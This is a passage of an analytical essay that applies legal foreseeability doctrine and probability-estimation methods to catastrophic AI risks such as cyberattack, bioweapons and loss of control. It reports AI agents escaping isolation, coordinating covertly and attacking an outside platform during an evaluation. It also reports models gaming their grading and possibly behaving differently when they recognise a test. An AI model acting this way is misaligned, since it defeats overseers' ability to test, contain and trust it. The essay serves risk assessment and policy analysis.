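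CEQ explained how this was supposed to work in its answers to public comments in the Federal Register. Evidence was credible if it came from theories or research methods that scientists generally accept, and agencies had to include minority views that met this standard. They did not have to state a probability, but CEQ encouraged them to do so when they had fairly reliable data. If missing information was essential to the choice, an agency had to obtain it unless the overall cost was "exorbitant". CEQ rejected the idea that this meant weighing the cost of the information against the severity of the harm.

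The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State without knowing how badly development around it would affect a herd of mule deer, and a lower court had ordered a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court reversed that order, holding that NEPA itself had never required such an analysis. It also quoted CEQ's assurance that its new rule kept the "duty to describe the consequences of a remote, but potentially severe impact". Because the duty now depended on scientific opinion, no one could extend it indefinitely by proposing further possible harms.

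The clause is no longer in force. It was still in the federal code in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* (2025), but that April an interim rule, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ)'s *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), removed all of CEQ's NEPA regulations. The final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), confirmed the removal on January 8, 2026. CEQ's stated reason concerned its legal authority, not remote catastrophes. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that told CEQ to write binding rules, and CEQ concluded that it probably had no authority without that order.

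Agencies now set their own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" in these reviews, so an agency that leaves out a remote catastrophe is probably safer from challenge than it would have been in 1990. The 1986 clause no longer binds anyone, but it remains a useful guide to the AI Act because it spells out how "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase the Act also uses, applies to improbable catastrophes.

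### Harms that need a criminal

Many AI catastrophes would require a human attacker. American appeals courts disagree about whether the duty to study a harm still applies when an attacker's crime would cause it. The dispute arose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to consider terrorism in its environmental reviews.

A local group challenged that refusal when the NRC licensed a spent-fuel storage facility at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC argued that an attack was too far removed from the license, that nobody could quantify the risk, that the group was in effect asking for a worst-case analysis, and that security secrets did not belong in a public process. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four arguments in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2006).

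The court's most useful answer for AI is that the NRC didn't need a numerical probability to study likely methods of attack, the weak points of the store and the possible releases of radiation. The NRC already studied these without one in its security work. The court also explained that an event isn't a "worst case" just because it is improbable. The group had asked about the range of effects that an attack would probably have, not how bad an attack could conceivably be.

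The decision required the NRC to consider the risk but left it free to reach its own conclusion. A later case shows how little that duty can require. When the Navy was planning to redevelop a site in San Diego, it considered the possibility of a terrorist attack and concluded that an attack was too speculative and remote to need full analysis, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Ninth Circuit held in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016) that the Navy had taken the required "hard look".

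The Third Circuit (2009) disagreed with the California decision. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing the plant's license for 20 years. The court required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the renewal and the harm, and found none. An attack would take both a criminal and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing attacks, and the NRC had no authority over the airspace. The judges compared the NRC to the makers of the fertilizer used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, whom the same court had held not responsible for the attack.

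The court had a second reason, which would have been enough on its own. The NRC had already found that the effects of an attack would be no worse than those of a severe accident, and New Jersey had offered no contrary evidence.

Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called the Third Circuit's reasoning on causation "troubling" because the court had not considered the purposes of NEPA. That criticism seems right, because rules about causation in injury cases help decide who should pay for a harm, while an advance study is meant to find the harm when somebody can still prevent it. The best argument for the Third Circuit is that an agency has limited staff, and studying dangers outside its control leaves less time for those it can control.

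An AI developer has much more control over misuse of its model than the NRC has over aircraft. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, close suspicious accounts, or keep the model's weights (the learned numbers it runs on) off the internet. Even on the Third Circuit's reasoning, a criminal's involvement is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer not to assess the harm. The AI laws mostly remove that excuse, since recital 110 of the AI Act mentions intentional misuse and SB 53 covers expert-level help with weapons.

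The two courts also drew different conclusions from the NRC's own precautions. The Ninth Circuit found it hard to see how the NRC could run a "top to bottom" security review against a threat and also call the threat remote and speculative. The Third Circuit answered that guarding against a danger does not by itself create a duty to study it. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a developer that employs a biosecurity team could not tell a regulator that biological risk is merely speculative. That reasoning could penalize careful developers, because a company that takes no precautions creates no such evidence against itself. A regulator could reduce the problem by looking at what developers in general guard against.

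### The collider cases

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva, run by the European research organization CERN. Before it reached full power, some people feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. That harm would have been so severe that, if severity alone could create a duty to act, it would have created one here.

Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in the United States in March 2008 over the Large Hadron Collider. The case failed because they had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and because the US government did not control the collider (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

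Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the most careful treatment of this question in *2 BvR 2502/08* (2010). A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press CERN to limit its collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger. She believed that, in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left.

Much of what the court said about severity supported her. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must protect people. A scientific project may go ahead only if a harm of "apocalyptic" size is practically excluded. The state must take precautions if there is an intelligible way for such a harm to happen and scientists are discussing it or at least cannot completely exclude it. If the state itself is taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

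A German woman who claimed that an atom-smasher would end the world lost her case because she could not give a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen, as a news report translated the phrase (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, held that anyone giving such a warning must at least address the arguments against it and must not contradict the established knowledge of the field. The warning also can't depend on a chain of events that was invented for the occasion and that nobody could check independently. Some of the woman's supporting theories had never been published or even outlined.

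The physicists had strong counterarguments. Cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere, without harm. Neutron stars and white dwarfs could not exist if tiny black holes destroyed the bodies they met. Even the minority who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, and most of the scientists who had studied the question considered those models refuted.

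The court then held that even a harm as large as the destruction of the Earth did not excuse the claimant from showing some conceivable link between the experiment and the disaster. Otherwise, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a large enough catastrophe, and officials could not tell which warnings were worth pursuing.

Another reason to insist on a link is that, without one, every warning has an equally good opposite. Somebody could claim that the collider will reveal the only way to save the Earth from an approaching black hole, and that stopping the experiment would kill everyone. The stakes are the same in the warning and its opposite, so severity can't help anyone choose between them.

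The rule can be hard on outsiders, who may be right to worry without knowing enough physics to explain why. The court partly addressed this problem by requiring the state to use the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis. The problem is greater with AI, because a developer often holds the best evidence about its own model. It would make little sense to let the company dismiss an outsider's warning as incoherent if the evidence it lacked were in the company's unpublished test results. The AI Act and the Code avoid much of this problem by making the developer do the assessment, so nobody else has to prove a case first.

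The court also distinguished the collider from its earlier cases on nuclear power. In those cases, everyone agreed that the plants contained deadly radioactive material, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, the dispute was about whether the danger existed at all. An AI harm can resemble either situation. Nobody doubts that a pathogen can kill a million people, for example, but it is much less clear how much a model adds to the danger.

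### What a developer can foresee before release

A negligence court usually considers foreseeability after someone has been hurt, when the path to the harm is easy to see. A developer has to consider it before release, relying on what it knows or could find out. In a 1973 nuclear case that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) quoted in its 1986 rule, American judges said that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable", but cannot avoid a study just because the study requires "some degree of forecasting".

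The word "reasonably" in the AI Act makes it hard for a developer to benefit from not looking for risks. Suppose an ordinary test costing a few thousand dollars would show that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, but the developer releases the model without running the test. The developer did not foresee the attack, but a reasonable developer would have, and the Act's definition covers foreseeable effects whether or not anyone foresaw them.

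Almost any harm looks speculative if a developer describes it in enough detail. Nobody can foresee that a particular student will use a particular model to alter a particular virus next March, but it is much easier to foresee that some of a model's many users will want help with a pathogen. The Ninth Circuit addressed this problem when it held that the NRC did not need the probability of a specific attack to study how attacks might happen. A developer should describe a scenario in enough detail to test it, but shouldn't treat the improbability of those details as evidence that the whole category of harm is remote.

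SB 53 omits "reasonably" before "foreseeable" but adds "material". One plausible reading is that a risk is foreseeable if there is a credible way for the harm to happen, and material if it is large enough to affect a sensible decision about the model. On that reading, severity would help make a risk material but could not make it foreseeable. California's courts have not yet settled this.

The Code requires companies that sign it to treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave out biological weapons by calling them speculative. It still has to decide which scenarios to examine within each category and which other risks to add, and the older cases can help with both decisions.

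They would also exclude some scenarios, such as a model writing a sentence that kills everyone who reads it. The harm would be enormous, but there is no known way for text to do this, and the fear of the collider fails for the same reason.

### Cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control

The next table applies the tests to three harms that the AI laws mention, using evidence available in December 2026.

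| | Scientific support short of proof | Close causal link | Coherent account | "Reasonably foreseeable" (AI Act) | "Foreseeable and material" (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes, from direct tests | Arguable, because a criminal would usually start the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the damage could exceed $1 billion |
| Biological weapon | Yes, but the size of the model's contribution is disputed | Arguable, for the same reason | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the model adds to what is publicly available |
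| Loss of control | Yes for agents that break out of their limits; weaker for mass deaths | Yes, because no outside criminal is needed | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the route to 50 deaths or $1 billion is less certain |

The evidence is strongest for cyberattack, and most of it is recent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was hardened against attack, and its designers had not planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

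The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't give the probability that an attack on a real company would succeed, but a harm can be foreseeable without that number. The result does show that a model can break into a well-protected network by itself, which was once the most doubtful link in the causal chain. The next link is that an attack can cause very large losses, as the NotPetya malware did after people wrote and released it in 2017. The White House estimated those losses at about $10 billion, although much of that was lost business and might not count as property damage under SB 53.

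The timing of these results shows how a harm can stop being speculative. No model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never beat the hard one. In early 2026, a developer could take an unaided attack on a hardened network seriously only by extrapolating. After April, developers had a solid basis for extrapolating, and since December a developer with a comparable model can hardly call such an attack conjecture. A developer may therefore have to include in its next assessment a harm that it reasonably left out of the last one.

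The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. These precautions are evidence of uncertainty, and only indirectly of danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a more direct test, a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group used an AI model and the internet, and the other used only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

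This trial doesn't justify a developer's dropping the scenario. Its pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with a model that somewhat lowers a novice's chances and with one that more than doubles them. The models tested also date from mid-2025, well before the ones now on sale. In *Pfizer*, a scientific committee's doubts did not reduce the risk to conjecture, and one inconclusive trial shouldn't do so here. The developer should consider the trial later, when estimating the scenario's probability.

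The rest of the chain is well supported. Some people do want to commit such attacks, and a lack of skill has stopped at least some of them. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. A model that could identify that mistake would remove an obstacle. The biological scenario is more like the nuclear cases in Germany than the collider case, because nobody disputes the underlying danger. In California, the developer could also argue that SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in similar form from other public sources.

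Loss of control had the weakest evidence of the three until recently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

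After this incident, a developer can't reasonably treat it as speculation that agents might escape their limits, coordinate, and attack an outside company. But the incident did not kill anyone. To kill a million people, agents would also have to gain access to something lethal, or to systems that people need to survive, and keep that access while people tried to stop them. Each of these steps is conceivable, but there is less evidence for the later ones.

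Some experts think the danger is close. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, spoke in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). A bare prediction would not satisfy the German court, even from an expert. But this one rests on a mechanism that researchers can test for. Training rewards models for high scores, and they learn to game the grading. Billions of years of harmless cosmic-ray collisions reassured physicists about the collider, but advanced AI agents have no comparable record.

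A developer can still divide the scenario into parts. It can test now whether its agents stay within a network's boundaries, whether they coordinate without permission, and whether its staff can shut them down. It can't test a worldwide takeover in the same way, so for that part it has to explain its reasoning and say which parts of that reasoning go beyond the evidence.

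## Estimating a probability when there is no record of the harm

The Code requires a developer to estimate the probability of each harm it includes in its assessment, using methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". The Code doesn't define those methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field, held a workshop with 22 experts, and found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

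The assessors who estimated the probability at 1 in 100,000 could have modeled the steps leading to the harm, asked experts, collected forecasts, counted near misses or tested the AI model. None of these methods directly measures the probability of a million deaths.

### Breaking the harm into steps

In the 1970s, there had been too few serious reactor accidents for nuclear engineers to estimate their probability from past cases. As Jackson and colleagues describe, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the results. Engineers had records of some of these smaller events, such as pump and valve failures, because they happen more often.

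An AI assessor can estimate the probability of an attack by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, but the result will be too low if the same attackers tend to succeed at every step. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and 10 percent of attackers would succeed at each. Multiplying the five figures gives 1 in 100,000. But suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, while the others succeed 2 percent of the time. The average at each step is still about 10 percent, but roughly 1 attack in 30 now gets through all five, more than 3,000 times the first estimate.

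The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. In this example, about two thirds of the attackers who pass the first step also pass the second. Conditional estimates are harder to make, and the number of pairs of factors that could be connected grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume the factors are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

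The most detailed attempt so far comes from the research organization SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the researchers multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimated these factors for attackers with little or no AI, then estimated how each would change as AI solved harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. Because each factor was uncertain, they repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from the estimated ranges, which produced a range for the total.

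With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell for espionage by the most capable groups and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators believed AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The declines were probably also partly an artifact of how the estimators had stated their ranges. Most of the estimators were language models playing cybersecurity experts. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. They predicted much larger increases in risk than the language models did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

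Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) uses a simpler model, with six factors, for biological attacks. It starts with the number of people who have some relevant training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would escape detection, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti compared a baseline with a future in which AI lets an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, assuming nobody adds new safeguards.

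### Asking experts and forecasters

When there is no record of a harm, someone has to estimate its probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already relies on expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants.

SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and each had to make about 50 such estimates for the single ransomware scenario. One expert predicted a value one-third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the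 number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's assumed abilities, and a regulator would most want reliable estimates for the more capable models.

A larger study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics. Their answers were for the year 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The next table compares the median expert's answers with Righetti's estimates and those of the six experts and five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's work. Each range in brackets is meant to have a 90 percent probability of containing the true value.

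| | Event | Baseline chance per year | Chance per year if AI reaches the stated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic killing over 10,000, caused by an attack by one to five people | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Median expert in the larger study | Any human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

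The three central figures are close, but they aren't independent. The reviewers had access to Righetti's analysis, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run their survey. The larger study also covered a different event. All three rows give a probability for the whole world, so a developer can't use any of them as the probability for its own model. If ten companies sell models with similar abilities, the developer still has to work out how much its own model adds to the risk.

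Broader questions produce estimates that are harder to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more if current trends continue. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or higher if those 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 10 percent if they all described the same event. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, so its figures can't be read as the probability of mass death.

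Researchers can check some forecasts against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the outcome of the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the outcome, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They thought the chance would double if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

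That last estimate is useful because it links a test result to a harm, but nobody has been able to check it. Someone who is good at predicting laboratory results may still be bad at judging very rare events. Checking a forecaster's estimate that a harm has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year would take many thousands of years.

### Counting near misses

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half the reactor's core. An assessor who had studied the Davis-Besse event would have had good evidence about the risk of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island.

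To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from near misses, the assessor multiplies their frequency by the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. Four near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, would give a probability of 1 in 250 per year. Engineers can estimate the chance that a stuck valve leads to a catastrophe because they know what else has to fail. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no comparable account of how much more would have had to go wrong before people died, so any estimate of that chance would have been largely a guess.

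Signatories of the European Commission's Code take near misses into account when they estimate risks, but the records are incomplete. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers publicize successes more than failures. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to exploit them. As more attackers use AI, it will be harder to know what they could have done without it. A rise in reported near misses can also just mean that companies have become better at reporting.

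The absence of a harm is evidence of how likely it is. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on their probability. The more chances a harm has had to occur without occurring, the lower that limit is.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose evaluators make 300 independent attempts to get a model to help with an attack, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The evaluators can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

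The 1 percent is an upper limit. The true rate could be far lower, but the tests provide almost no evidence of how much lower. A model that fails once in a million attempts would pass all 300 tests 99.97 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 97 percent of the time. Over 10 million real attempts, the first model would fail about 10 times and the second about 1,000 times.

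Even the 1 percent limit holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request amount to little more than a single test. Attackers also look for a trick that works, then share and reuse it, so their requests aren't a random sample.

Several things would have to happen between a failed test and a million deaths. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission, warned that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the most advanced ones can still be dangerous.

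Companies nevertheless tend to rely on capability tests instead of probabilities, and the Code partly allows this. Signatories have to estimate probabilities, but they must use capabilities to define the tiers by which they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Adding risk estimates to those tiers is optional. The practical argument for capability tests is that two laboratories can run the same test and compare scores, while their probability estimates may differ a hundredfold for reasons neither can verify. But a company can measure its model's abilities very precisely without learning how likely a catastrophe is.

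### Why tests can understate the danger

A test measures only the abilities that evaluators manage to draw out of the model. Evaluators may have a week and simple tools, while attackers may have months and better software. If a model completes a hacking task in 5 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The Code lists weak elicitation, which is the failure to draw out a model's full ability, among the errors that a signatory's safety margin must allow for.

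The model might also behave differently because it recognizes the test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model could learn something similar without anyone programming it, if its training rewarded good behavior mainly in situations that look like tests. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues raised this concern, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because even three million clean results would show only how the model behaves when it is being tested.

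Capabilities can also grow after the assessment. A company can connect an existing model to new tools or let it work longer on each answer, and users find better ways to prompt it. Capabilities improve even faster with new models. On Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent of the tasks, and Claude 4.5, released later in 2025, solved about 60 percent. SaferAI's main results are for attackers using the AI of October 2025, well before any model could break into a hardened network unaided. SaferAI also estimated the risk from AI that can reliably complete all the benchmark tasks. Those estimates are significantly higher and probably describe today's attackers better.

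Tests can also overstate the danger, for example when they include no active defenders, so an assessor can't just raise every score. But a developer that wants to release its model has less reason to look for errors that make the model seem too safe.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe, and concludes that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not adopt that number. It is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and the argument might be flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

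P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the second half of the formula is one in a million. The first half is about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the developer's figure. If the developer refined its calculation to reach one in ten billion, the total would hardly change.

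An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even experts who know that lives are at stake make serious mistakes. In 1954, American weapon designers expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

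When an estimate is near the middle of the scale, doubt about the argument behind it could just as well mean that the danger is lower. But when an argument puts the probability at one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, as with the collider, a fear without a plausible mechanism is no better supported than its opposite. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong, the estimate in the example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

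The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw would add only one in a billion to the risk, doubling the developer's figure.

With the original numbers, the possibility of a flaw would raise the assessors' estimate of 1 in 100,000 by only a tenth. But an AI risk model that rests on expert guesses and last year's benchmarks is much less reliable than a physics paper. If the model had a 1 in 10 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw were 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw would add 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the assessors' own estimate.

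The best protection against an error in a safety argument is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge. Their argument from the survival of dense stars would hold even if both claims were wrong. An AI developer could similarly combine strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability with separate evidence that its safeguards would stop an attacker even if the model had that ability. Two risk models that use the same benchmark scores would offer much less protection, because one bad benchmark could undermine both.

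*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the courts. It describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the collider below 1 in 10^40. The likelihood that this estimate is wrong matters far more than the number he gave. A judge or regulator who can't redo the calculation can still ask who checked it and whether any independent evidence supports it.

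### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Governments might do better to ignore estimates this fragile. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued for something close to this in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and nobody can measure how good they are at predicting an event that could happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments should not impose burdensome restrictions based on numbers that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide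 range of probabilities.

Surveys support their complaint. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the existential risk from AI, the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median was 5 percent and the mean about 16 percent, so the choice of average alone changes the estimate about threefold. Language models' answers varied much less, clustering around 10 percent. Their agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since the models learned from much of the same text.

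*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already replied to this kind of skepticism by arguing that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke apart in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on. By the same reasoning, a regulator who does not know the probability of harm still treats it as low by allowing a release or as high by blocking one.

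The reply shows that somebody has to make a judgment, but not that writing it down as "5 percent" improves it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend inaction either, but they face the difficulty that few policies make sense at every probability. A duty to report incidents may be a small enough burden to justify even if the probability is very low, but a six-month delay for testing is not.

The case against numerical estimates is strongest for extinction, where almost everything is unknown. In a model of a biological attack, researchers can measure some of the factors, such as how many novices succeed in a laboratory with AI's help. Putting numbers on the others shows where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one expects ten attackers and the other expects a thousand. A developer should therefore report a range and give reasons for its estimate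 of each factor, and a regulator should be more interested in those reasons than in the final figure.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Even a careful model leaves out disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (*Dark Speculation*, 2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the exercise would gradually reduce the number of unimagined disasters. The two groups should be independent because people who have spent months on a frightening scenario may overestimate its probability.

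*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes a way for the US government to start making such estimates. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program that shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks between insurers and the government. Each year, the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers in the market have had to answer. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider. In one modeled attack on nuclear plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

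Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. They note that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, but a working market now exists. The existing program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. They concede that an AI disaster could be global or set off further disasters, but reply that insurers already estimate losses from epidemics and cyberattacks, whatever the cause.

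The terrorism exercise, however, estimates how much an attack would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters, but a loss estimate alone can't do that, because even an absurd scenario can involve enormous losses. The AI version would also need underwriters to estimate probabilities, as in *Dark Speculation*, and they would face the same lack of records as everyone else. Insurers also count only the losses their policies cover, which in an epidemic could be a small part of the harm. In the million-death case, the exercise would be more useful for finding losses a developer had overlooked than for checking whether 1 in 100,000 was the right probability.

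## Combining probability and severity

If the assessors settle on 1 in 100,000 as their best estimate for the million-death event, they still have to decide how it compares with smaller but much more likely harms. Different ways of combining probability and severity rank the same hazards differently.

Three hypothetical hazards illustrate the differences. Hazard A has a 10 percent chance per year of killing 100 people, for example through a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Hazard B is the running example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths. Hazard C has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the same number of deaths as Hazard B.

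| Rule | How it works | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Multiply probability by deaths | 10 deaths a year | 10 deaths a year | 0.1 deaths a year |
| Hand formula | Spend up to the expected harm, at $10 million a life | $100 million a year | $100 million a year | $1 million a year |
| Severity-first | Examine probability only if more than 10,000 people could die | Dropped | Examined | Examined |
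| Probability-first | Examine severity only if the chance is above 1 in 1,000 | Examined | Dropped | Dropped |
| Risk matrix | Score probability and severity from 1 to 3, then multiply | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra weight on severity | Raise deaths to the power 1.2, then multiply by probability | 25 | 158 | 1.6 |
| Maximin | Compare only the worst outcomes | 100 deaths | 1 million deaths | 1 million deaths |

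None of the rules ranks C above B, but they disagree about whether A or B is worse.

### Expected harm and the Hand formula

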